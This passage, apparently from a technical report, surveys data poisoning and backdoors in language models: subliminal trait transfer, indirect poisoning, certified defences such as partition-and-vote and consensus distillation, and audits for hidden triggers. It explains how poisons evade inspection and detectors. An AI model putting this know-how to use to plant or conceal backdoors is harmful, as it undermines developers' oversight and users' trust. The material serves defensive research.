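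LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, had published a score estimating how likely each image was to be unsafe, and Thiel concentrated on images with high scores. He then used PhotoDNA, which compares perceptual hashes of images with those of known abuse material, so he did not have to view or keep the pictures. To find images missing from PhotoDNA's database, he used a classifier and searched for pictures with embeddings close to those of confirmed matches. Outside checks, including by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008 of the entries.

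The true number was probably higher. Many of the listed addresses no longer worked by 2023, so nobody could check what they had pointed to, and hashes only identify images the authorities already know about.

LAION took LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M offline that month. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. It had compared its links and image hashes with lists from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, so it did not have to look at the images either. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. People with old copies could compare them with the new release and delete the same entries, but LAION could not make them do so. The new release also did not change models already trained on the old one.

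Thiel's audit worked because he knew exactly what he was looking for and had a database of known examples. Reviewers looking for an unknown backdoor don't know what form it takes and have no examples to compare against.

### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

Reading is even less reliable when the data contains no visible sign of what it will teach, as in subliminal learning. The earlier example used paraphrased text, but Cloud, Le and colleagues had already shown the effect in 2025 using only numbers. Their teacher model, which had a favourite animal, continued sequences of random numbers, and a filter kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained on these sequences and often named the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

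*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how subliminal learning works. One explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal state in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student can learn to pick the same numbers by shifting its own state the same way, and it then acquires the teacher's love of the animal too. This would also explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. In the original experiments, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from another company, but Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different models.

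How the student is trained matters as much as the data. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. Students with all their parameters trained named the cat as their favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for students trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. The researchers suggest that a restricted student has to find a simple way to imitate the teacher, and that adopting its preference is one.

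Results from Feng and colleagues contradict the claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that medium-sized adapters transfer the most and full fine-tuning transfers nothing. The earlier experiments used the same learning rate for every adapter size. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the most. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. However, for each set-up they reported the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures are better evidence of how much transfer is possible than of how much is typical.

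Student models with larger adapters picked up less of the bias from 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences than from two passes over 25,800 distinct ones. A developer who buys more synthetic text from a biased model may therefore strengthen the bias, even if every document passes inspection. A small trial run can also make a dataset look safe when a full training run on it would not be safe.

Other conditions make the effect less reliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that a student trained with a system prompt naming ChatGPT called the wolf its favourite animal 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with a prompt naming Qwen. The untrained model chose the wolf 8.9% of the time. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for the more complex opinion that AI is superior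 to humans.

More complex behaviour can get through, though. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with those names and for none with men's names. The figure was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had not seen in training. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone and aren't included in an ordinary text dataset. Another version of the experiment used only the text, but with 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

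Preference data can carry hidden traits even when none of its text is newly written. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can pass a trait to a neutral student just by choosing which of two answers is better. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that selects pairs from existing public datasets. Each pair is genuine and predates the attack, and the bias comes from which pairs are kept. Reviewers who read the pairs one by one would have no reason to reject any of them. They would have to compare the selection with the full dataset and ask why the other pairs were left out.

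The hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted are less clear-cut. Unlike the number sequences, their data consisted of ordinary answers to everyday instructions, and it passed on the preferences even when different companies had built the teacher and the student. Feng and colleagues cite later analyses that found subtle traces of the preference in the text, and say that people and language models can often identify them. For example, the informed reviewer removed one answer from the pro-British dataset that called a grieving friend "love" and another that listed "bin liners" among things to buy for a party. When another model paraphrased the answers, the bin liners became trash bags. In most cases, paraphrasing also weakened the effect more than the filters did. Mentions of Reagan by GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, fell from 78% to 24%, though mentions of the United Kingdom rose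 from 36% to 52%.

Clean data may also help more here than against ordinary backdoors. In one comparison by Draganov and colleagues, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than the number. That share, 40% in both cases, is far higher than an outsider could reach in pretraining data, but a vendor who supplies much of a fine-tuning set could reach it.

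Indirect poisoning also hides the intended behaviour, by leaving it out of the data. Bouaziz and colleagues wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained on their data. They chose a random secret prompt and a random secret response, and included neither in the data. They then crafted other documents, less than 0.005% of the training tokens, to push the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the secret would. After training, models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters ranked the secret response unusually high among their predictions. For the largest model, the probability of this happening by chance was below 10^−55. Scores on standard benchmarks did not noticeably change.

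Searching the corpus for the secret prompt or response would find nothing. The crafted documents are easy to spot, however, because they are the strings of unrelated fragments that the quality classifier rejected. A reviewer could see that they were junk but could not tell what they did. Making them also required knowing the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make such documents harder to detect.

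## Training so that no single source decides the result

Reviewers will miss some poisoned data, so a developer also needs training methods that limit the damage when a bad source stays in the corpus. Source-aware training does this by using information about which source each example came from. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) worked out how much that information helps in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*.

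### What a learner gains from knowing the sources

In this setting, several sources each supply the same number of examples. An attacker sees all the data, knows how the learner works, and can rewrite everything in a fixed fraction of the sources. The goal is to train a model whose error is close to the lowest that any model of its type could reach.

A learner can't eliminate an attacker's influence if it gets one pooled dataset and the attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of the examples, however large the dataset is. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that corrupting a fraction α of the examples can keep the error at α/(1 − α) or more, which is about 11% when α is 10%. But if the learner knows which source each example came from and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources, the error can get arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided each source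 supplies enough examples.

One algorithm compares the sources two at a time. For each pair, it finds the model whose error differs most between the two sources and uses that difference as the distance between them. It keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, then trains a model on the sources it kept. Honest sources pass because they are close to each other. A corrupted source can pass only by staying close to at least one honest source, which limits how far it can mislead the model.

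Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that a learner loses this guarantee if it merges the sources first. Suppose ten sources supply 1,000 labelled emails each, and one source is corrupted. The nine honest sources contain 500 copies of an unusual kind of email, all correctly labelled as harmless. The corrupted source adds 500 identical emails labelled as spam, so the merged data contains 500 of each label. The merged data would be the same if these emails really were spam and the attacker had added the 500 harmless labels, so no learner can do better than guess. Ten times as much data would not help, because it would contain 5,000 of each label. A learner that keeps the sources separate can use the fact that nine of them agree and all the contrary labels come from one.

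Adding sources may not help either, if the same share of them is corrupted. Suppose there are 1,000 sources, 200 of them corrupted, and the unusual email now appears in only 150 of the 800 honest sources. The attacker copies those 150 sources and changes only the email's label. The learner then has 150 sources that label it harmless and 150 otherwise identical ones that label it spam. With 10,000 sources, there would be 1,500 of each. Larger sources do help, because once every honest source contains the email, correct labels outnumber wrong ones 800 to 200. The error that an attacker can force this way is proportional to α/*m*, where *m* is the number of examples per source, and does not depend on the number of sources.

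### More sources or larger ones

The main result of Konstantinov and colleagues is an upper limit on the extra error, meaning the error above the best possible. If a learner's estimates become more precise at a rate of 1/√(number of examples), which is common, the limit is roughly

extra error ≤ 2/√(honest examples) + 6α/√*m*

The formula leaves out some constants and logarithms, so its results are useful for comparison but not as predictions. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the error added by corruption. The table applies the formula to 100,000 examples.

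| Sources | Examples per source | Corrupted sources | Limited data | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 (10%) | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 (1%) | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2 (20%) | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 (20%) | 0.007 | 0.038 |

If only one source is corrupted, moving from 10 sources to 100 cuts the corruption term to about a third. If 20% of the sources are corrupted in both cases, the same move roughly triples it, because smaller sources are harder to compare. Spreading data over more sources therefore defends well against a stolen password, which affects one source, but poorly against an attacker who can buy a fifth of the domains on a list.

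An honest participant benefits from sharing data even in the worst row. If it trained only on its own 1,000 clean examples, its limit would be about 0.063 (2/√1,000), compared with 0.045 using all 100 sources, 20 of which are corrupted.

All of this assumes that honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution. That is plausible for 20 teams of annotators who label random portions of the same prompts, but false for a corpus of news, program code and French novels, where an honest source may look as odd as a corrupted one. Konstantinov and colleagues mention a 2018 result by Qiao for honest sources that label inputs the same way but contain different kinds of input. A learner can then build a reliable model for each source, but cannot build a single model that is reliable for all of them.

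The theory also doesn't account for the computation required, and nobody could search every possible language model for the one that scores two sources most differently. Its guarantee limits average error, which gives little protection against backdoors because triggers hardly ever appear in honest data.

### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a way to protect individual answers without comparing sources. The method divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and gives the answer that most of the models choose. Each example belongs to only one shard, so adding or removing it can change at most one vote.

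Suppose 20 models vote on an answer, with 15 for the winner, 3 for the runner-up and 2 for something else. An attacker who controls five shards can at worst move five votes from the winner to the runner-up, which makes it 10 to 8. The answer stays the same. A sixth corrupted shard would produce a 9–9 tie, and the result would depend on the rule for breaking ties. In general,

shards that cannot change the answer = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

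with one vote subtracted from the difference first if the runner-up would win a tie.

This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, because it assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of a shard's vote. It does need a fixed way of assigning examples to shards. Levine and Feizi compute each example's shard from its content, so that inserting one example doesn't move any others. They also fix the order of the data and the random seed, because otherwise a model's vote could change by chance.

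This method gives more protection when more of the models agree. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test answers would stay the same even if an attacker inserted or deleted more than 500 training images. The figure was 20 for German traffic signs and only nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Models trained on small shards presumably disagree more on harder tasks, so the winning answer has a narrower margin. An altered image counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion, so it can affect two shards.

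### Keeping each source in one shard

Levine and Feizi measure poisoning by the number of examples, but a corrupted source may supply thousands. If a developer splits documents individually across 20 shards, 250 planted documents would put about 12 in each. Every shard then contains poison, so their guarantee no longer holds. Twelve would probably be too few for a backdoor in practice, but an attacker who planted 5,000 documents would get about 250 into every shard.

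The developer can avoid this by assigning whole sources to shards, for example by computing the shard from the owner's name. All of an owner's documents then train the same model, so a corrupted owner can change only one vote, however many documents it supplied. If the vote is 15 to 3, five corrupted owners cannot change the answer.

This largely removes the drawback of adding sources. In the earlier example with 1,000 sources, the chance that at least one of them would plant a backdoor was 63%. Changing a 15–3 vote would take at least six bad sources, in six different shards. The chance of having six or more bad sources is about 0.06%, as long as the sources are independent.

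The calculation fails if one operator runs many sources under different names. A developer who treated the Pravda network's 190 sites as separately owned would almost certainly put some of them in every shard. The method can also suppress information from an honest source. If only one source in the corpus covers a subject, 19 of the 20 models have no training data on it, and their guesses can outvote the model that does.

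### Guarantees for generated text

Voting is harder to apply to a language model, because it writes one token at a time and each token affects those that follow. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), the shard models vote on every token. They all continue from the winning token, so each vote is based on the same preceding text.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker with a given budget can't change the model's output, while validity means that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Stability is often stricter than necessary because it also rules out harmless changes in wording, such as between "To clean the counter" and "You should clean the counter".

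Suppose 20 models are completing advice that begins "mix the bleach with". Twelve vote for "water", eight for "cold", and none for "ammonia", which would produce a toxic gas. Two corrupted shards could tie "water" and "cold" at 10 votes each, so stability holds against only one. To make "ammonia" win, the attacker has to overtake both of the other words. Six corrupted shards could at best make the vote 7–7–6, with "ammonia" still losing, but a seventh could produce a tie. Validity therefore holds against six. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, does this calculation for any set of votes by taking votes from the leading word first, then from the top two together, and so on.

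The researchers tested the method on an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different valid tool. The highest possible figure with 500 shards is about 250, so the models were nearly unanimous on that request.

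A certified answer can still be wrong. The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker did not compare it with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much dividing the data reduced accuracy. The 0.5% figure also applies only to an attacker who can change just a few examples. A vendor who supplied 1,000 of the 50,000 examples would have data in about 430 of the 500 shards if the examples were assigned at random, far more than the certificate covers.

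In another test, Ghitu and Wicker divided HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, into 20 shards. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which they could guarantee the first token of the answer from OLMo-1B, one of their models. The first token matters because it often determines whether a model refuses a harmful request.

| Changed examples | Stability, plain vote | Stability, with a run-off vote | Validity, each prompt separately | Validity, 100 prompts together |
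|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 99.0% |

The run-off, a refinement of Deep Partition Aggregation from 2023, holds a second vote between the leading candidates. The last column gives the attacker a single budget for 100 prompts. The nine shards that would be most useful for changing one answer are usually not the best nine for another, so a fixed choice of nine shards changes few answers overall. (The stability and validity tests used slightly different sampling settings, so their columns are only roughly comparable.)

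Longer answers are guaranteed to stay stable for only a few tokens. With the plain vote, the guaranteed part averaged 6.1 tokens against one changed example and half a token against nine. Altering nine preference pairs is also a very small attack. If each shard held one vendor's data, the same figures would apply to nine corrupted vendors out of 20, a much more useful guarantee.

### How voting did against a real attack

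Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their own system. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a model would bring up a certain subject, such as Donald Trump or Tesla, when the prompt ended with a short everyday question. They measured success as how much more often the model mentioned the subject than a model trained on clean data did. For OLMo-1B and Trump, success fell from 35.7% with a single model to 1.49% with 20 voting models. Success fell in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two sampling settings. The highest rate after voting was 5.73%, down from 48.9%.

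These results are much stronger than the certificates guarantee, because poison that makes up 10% of the whole dataset can reach all 20 shards, and the certificates cover nine at most. The vote may not fully explain the results, either. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total amount of training equal, so the single model had 5,000 training steps and each shard model only 250. At 80 preference pairs per step, the single OLMo-1B model processed about 40,000 poisoned pairs, counting repeats, and each shard model about 2,000. Since the number of poisoned examples matters so much for backdoors, lighter training alone might have weakened the attack. Testing one shard model by itself would help separate the two explanations.

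All the shard models also started from the same pretrained model. A backdoor planted during pretraining could therefore be present in all 20, in which case all 20 would vote for the backdoored output. Extending the protection to pretraining would require training each shard model from scratch on its own part of the corpus. If a corpus like Olmo 3's, with 5.93 trillion tokens, were split among 20 models, each would get about 300 billion.

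### Learning only what the sources agree on

An ensemble has to run all its models for every token. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proposes Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, which also compares separately trained models but leaves the developer with just one. It is meant for fine-tuning data from several vendors, any of whom may have corrupted every example they supplied.

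The developer first fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model, called a teacher, on each vendor's data. The developer then keeps the vendors' prompts, discards their answers, and has the teachers write new answers together. At each step, every teacher gives a probability for each possible next token, a rule combines the probabilities, and the program picks a token from the result. Finally, the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on the new answers.

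The protection depends mostly on the rule for combining the teachers' probabilities. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.01. A teacher trained on corrupted data raises it to 0.50, and a teacher trained on clean data leaves it at 0.01. Averaging the two gives 0.255, so one bad source has made the token about 25 times as likely. The base-relative rule changes a probability only if every teacher moved it in the same direction. Only one teacher moved this one, so the rule keeps the base model's 0.01. If the second teacher had also raised the probability, to 0.30, the rule would have used the smaller increase and given 0.30. In either case, the rule then scales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1, which can shift them slightly.

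A simpler rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token. It also yields 0.01 in this example, but it works less well when the teachers have little in common. In one of Narang and colleagues' examples, the base model gives a token a probability of 0.30, one teacher gives it 0.92 and another gives it 0.05. The minimum is 0.05, but the minimums for all the tokens add up to only 0.13, so scaling them to sum to 1 raises this token's probability to 0.38. The base-relative rule returns 0.30.

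The method assumes that the developer knows which vendor supplied each example, and that more vendors teach the useful behaviour than teach any one harmful behaviour. Unlike Konstantinov and colleagues, Narang and colleagues don't assume that most sources are honest. Their method allows five of six vendors to teach the same harmful behaviour, as long as all six teach the useful one.

In one experiment, five teacher models learned from harmful medical advice and a sixth learned from sound advice. All six also learned to end their answers with a joke, which stood in for a useful skill. The table shows the results for 320 answers to medical questions. The pooled model was trained on all six datasets together, and the merged model averaged the changes that fine-tuning made to the six teachers.

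| Method | Harmful answers | Answers ending with a joke |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 3 | 0 |
| Pooled training | 28 | 280 |
| Merged weights | 43 | 268 |
| Teachers together, minimum rule | 22 | 257 |
| Teachers together, base-relative rule | 5 | 251 |
| Student of the base-relative teachers | 12 | 203 |

The base-relative rule removed most of the harm and only slightly reduced performance on jokes. The student did noticeably worse than its teachers on both measures, though it was still less harmful than the pooled or merged model. Narang and colleagues caution that the two runs differed in other ways, so distillation may not account for the whole gap. They also tried an older method that accepts or rejects complete answers. It returned only 89 answers to the 320 questions, two of them harmful.

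Students stayed closer to their teachers in the other experiments. In one, two sources taught the model the joke, and each also taught it to begin answers with a different word. The student kept the joke in 94.1% of answers and never used either word. In a test of subliminal learning, the student kept the joke in 86.2% of answers, and its preference for the two planted animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's.

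A more practical test used MASSIVE, a dataset for recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant. Four teachers learned this task, and one, two or three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The students recognised the request in 86.4% to 87.5% of cases, about as often as the teachers, compared with 65.8% for the base model. Between 2.5% and 5% of their medical answers were harmful. On 320 general questions, the students gave 3 to 6 seriously misaligned answers, compared with 12 to 34 for pooled training and merged weights.

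### When agreement misleads

Requiring every teacher to agree lets any one source block useful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. When Narang and colleagues removed the jokes from one of four sources, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. A single vendor could therefore deliberately keep the model from learning a skill by leaving it out of the data they supply.

The developer can require only some of the teachers to agree. With a threshold of three out of four, the teachers produced 104 jokes in 128 answers and their student produced 115. But with the same threshold, the number of answers giving harmful medical advice, out of 80, rose from 1 with one bad teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three. A good threshold is higher than the number of sources that might share a harmful behaviour, but no higher than the number that teach the useful one. The developer can only estimate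 both numbers.

Teachers can also agree on a behaviour but express it in different words. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 in 128. Narang and colleagues raised this to 111 in 128 by having each teacher draft several short continuations and treating drafts with similar meanings as support for each other. The two labels are an easy case, and Narang and colleagues say richer differences in wording will need more care.

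The experiments don't establish that data from real vendors would differ in the way the method needs. In the MASSIVE test, all four teachers used the same examples of the main task, and the bad teachers differed from each other only in their random seeds. Narang and colleagues point out that one party posing as several vendors could create false agreement, and that nobody has tested the method against an attacker who knows the rule. A backdoor in the base model would also be a problem, because the base-relative rule returns to that model whenever the teachers disagree.

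None of the three main experiments used a backdoor with a trigger. The method may still help against one, because it keeps the vendors' prompts, including any that contain the trigger, and replaces the answers. If the clean teachers ignore the trigger, the student would learn ordinary answers to those prompts, which would work directly against the backdoor.

### Separate parts for separate owners

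FlexOlmo, the model mentioned earlier for separately held data, keeps the sources separate in the finished model. Shi and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several small networks (experts) and a router that chooses which of them process each token.

Every data owner starts from the same public 7-billion-parameter model. The owner adds a copy of the model's experts next to the originals and trains the copy, along with a short list of numbers that the router uses to match text to the new expert. Everything else stays frozen, so each new expert learns to work with the public one and therefore with the other new experts, even though their owners never share data. The developer then combines all the experts and their router numbers into one model.

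The final version had eight experts, one public and seven from owners, and used four for each token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best alternative, which averaged the predictions of separately trained models. Keeping the owners apart reduced quality only slightly. In a smaller test with four experts, the model scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

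This separation guarantees that an owner's data affects only that owner's part of the model. Poisoning a news publisher's data doesn't change the mathematics expert's parameters, and removing the publisher's expert removes the publisher's data from the model. An optional final step weakens this guarantee slightly by adjusting all the experts' router numbers together. It uses public texts chosen to resemble each owner's private data, so one owner's choice of texts can affect how the router treats the other owners' experts.

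While the publisher's expert is active, its separate training gives no protection against what it does. In each layer, the model adds up the outputs of the four chosen experts, weighted by the router's scores:

layer output = sum of (router weight × expert output)

A corrupted expert doesn't need a majority to affect the result. Even with a quarter of the weight, it contributes to a sum that passes to every later layer, and the formula doesn't limit how large its output can be. Its owner also supplies the router numbers that help determine when the model uses it. With partition and vote, by contrast, a corrupted model has one vote whatever it does.

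The developer also has fewer chances to catch a problem beforehand. The data never leaves its owner, so nobody else can search it, sample it or check where it came from. The owner delivers trained parameters and could alter them directly without poisoning any data. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for owners with confidential or licensed data, not as a defence against hostile ones, and their main experiments include no malicious contributor. The design does make one check easier, since a developer can run the same prompts with and without an owner's expert and compare the answers.

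## Testing the trained model for injected behaviour

Some corrupted data will get past every measure described so far, so a developer also needs to test the finished model. In a behavioural audit, auditors look for unwanted behaviour in the model's answers or its internal workings. They can detect a slanted opinion fairly reliably if they know which subject to ask about. Finding a backdoor is much harder, because they have to discover a trigger that somebody else chose.

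### Planning an audit

An audit starts with a specific suspicion, for example, that a new vendor's data makes the model favour HP printers over Epson ones. The auditor also decides in advance how large a shift would matter, since almost any two models differ measurably when tested on enough prompts.

The next step is to choose a comparison model. An earlier version of the same model requires no extra training, but it may differ in many ways unrelated to the vendor. A model trained on the same data without the vendor's share isolates the vendor's effect, but it requires another training run. Some of the difference between the models will still be due to chance, so it helps to train two or three comparison models with different random seeds.

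The prompts should cover many questions, and each brand should come first in half of them, because a model may favour whichever is named first. The auditor also adds control questions about products that the vendor has no reason to promote. If the answers to the control questions shift just as much, the cause is probably something other than the suspected bias.

Both models then answer the same prompts, and the auditor compares how often each favours HP. If the difference is surprising, the auditor runs a second test with new prompts, because an audit of 100 subjects at the usual 5% significance level would flag about five even if the data had changed nothing. If the second test confirms the difference, the auditor varies the wording and subject to see how far the behaviour extends, then looks for the documents that caused it.

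### How many prompts to use

The number of prompts depends on the size of the shift and on two error rates. At 5% significance, an audit of two equally biased models will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. At 80% power, an audit will detect a real shift of the chosen size 80% of the time. If the shares of answers favouring HP are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

prompts per model ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

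where 7.85 comes from the two error rates.

In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, the lowest poison rate raised the largest model's preference from 52.5% to 63.7% before fine-tuning, a shift that takes about 300 prompts per model to detect. After fine-tuning, the shift was only from 51.3% to 53.6%, which takes about 7,400 prompts per model to detect. An auditor who used 300 at that stage would have less than a one in ten chance of noticing the shift.

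Testing a model before post-training can reveal a bias with far less effort than testing it afterwards. It can also show that a source is bad even if post-training later hides most of the evidence. The developer still has to test after post-training, because fine-tuning and preference data can introduce new problems. Outsiders can often run only the later test, since many companies don't release the earlier version of the model.

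The formula assumes independent prompts. Twenty questions reworded 370 times each make 7,400 prompts, but they give little evidence of how the model would answer other questions. On the other hand, the formula does not account for both models answering the same prompts. If the models agree on 90% of the prompts, a paired test, which uses only the disagreements, can detect the smaller shift with about 1,500 prompts.

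### Why standard benchmarks miss poisoning

A benchmark score averages over many subjects, so it can hide poisoning that affects only one. Suppose a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions, five of them about vaccines, and a clean model answers 600 correctly, including three of the five. If poisoning makes the model get all five wrong, its score falls from 60.0% to 59.7%. Nobody would notice that drop, because the margin of error on such a score is about three percentage points either way.

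In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write articles containing medical falsehoods. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public training dataset, with these articles and trained new models on the result. They left text on other medical subjects unchanged as controls. Clinicians then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

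Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to give harmful answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this meant one million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles on vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks commonly used for medical models.

Alber and colleagues also proposed checking answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". A program extracts the medical claims from an answer, converts them to the graph's format, and flags the answer if any claim is missing from the graph. This caught 91.9% of harmful passages. About one flagged passage in five was harmless, based on the reported F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flagged passages that are harmful.

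The check works because the graph does not come from the training corpus, so a bad source in the corpus cannot corrupt both. However, the check is only as complete as the graph. The graph may lack a correct claim about a new drug, and a claim that names the right drug but the wrong dose could pass the check. Few subjects outside medicine have such a detailed database.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

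Ordinary prompts almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, and a trigger longer than a token or two is impractical to find by guessing. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token strings. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 1,000 years.

**Optimisation over inputs** uses a guided search, rather than guessing, to find tokens that make the model comply with a harmful request. The program adds a few arbitrary tokens to the request, calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to comply, tries some of them, keeps the best, and repeats. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the model's weights (its parameters) and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model to compare.

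Three versions of the search never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Finding such a string reveals a weakness in the model but is not evidence of a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues got better results from a simple look-up. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had put the real trigger on the list and inserted every candidate in the position used during training, which a real auditor could not do. The look-up also required about 3.6 million answers per model, and testing every pair of tokens would require 86 billion.

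**Recovering memorised training text** can produce a much shorter list of candidates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that gets a model to output the poisoned examples it was trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how the model picks its words. Models often respond with text from their fine-tuning data, and backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones.

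The scanner then collects strings that recur in this text and tries each one as a trigger. It looks for three signs:

- The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.
- The output becomes less random, since a backdoor usually narrows what the model will write.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.

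The scanner keeps the ten best candidate triggers and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often works too. In the smallest models tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 with one that inserted security flaws into code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It detected 83% of the Llama models with a fixed-phrase backdoor, compared with 77% for BAIT, an earlier method that tries to reconstruct the output, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the output beforehand.

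The models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters and acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. A few hundred documents among the billions used in pretraining may leave a much weaker memory than that. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also works best on fixed outputs and needs the model's files, so it can't test a model available only through an online service.

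**Signs in internal activations**, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, can reveal a trigger without relying on memorised text. This is easy when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in models that switched to French or German when triggered, internal features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. This method can confirm a suspected trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to compare.

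In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its reaction to the trigger, because the trigger hardly ever appears in those prompts. The auditor then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and reads those on which their activations differ most.

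In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. It differed enormously from the comparison model on such prompts and much less, but still noticeably, on related ones. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger by following up the smaller differences.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight backdoored models. The first ten places scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are all at the top, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers, although they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. The method would fail if the public model had the same backdoor, because both models would react to the trigger in the same way.

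This ranking does not show whether anything is wrong, so a person still has to judge the prompts at the top. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Models contain many harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so a search for all conditional behaviours would produce a very large number of false alarms.

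The Microsoft results suggest that this is too pessimistic for crude backdoors, since the scanner found most fixed phrases without being given them in advance. But its final step used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so the auditor still needed a rough idea of the behaviour.

### Poisoned tasks without a trigger phrase

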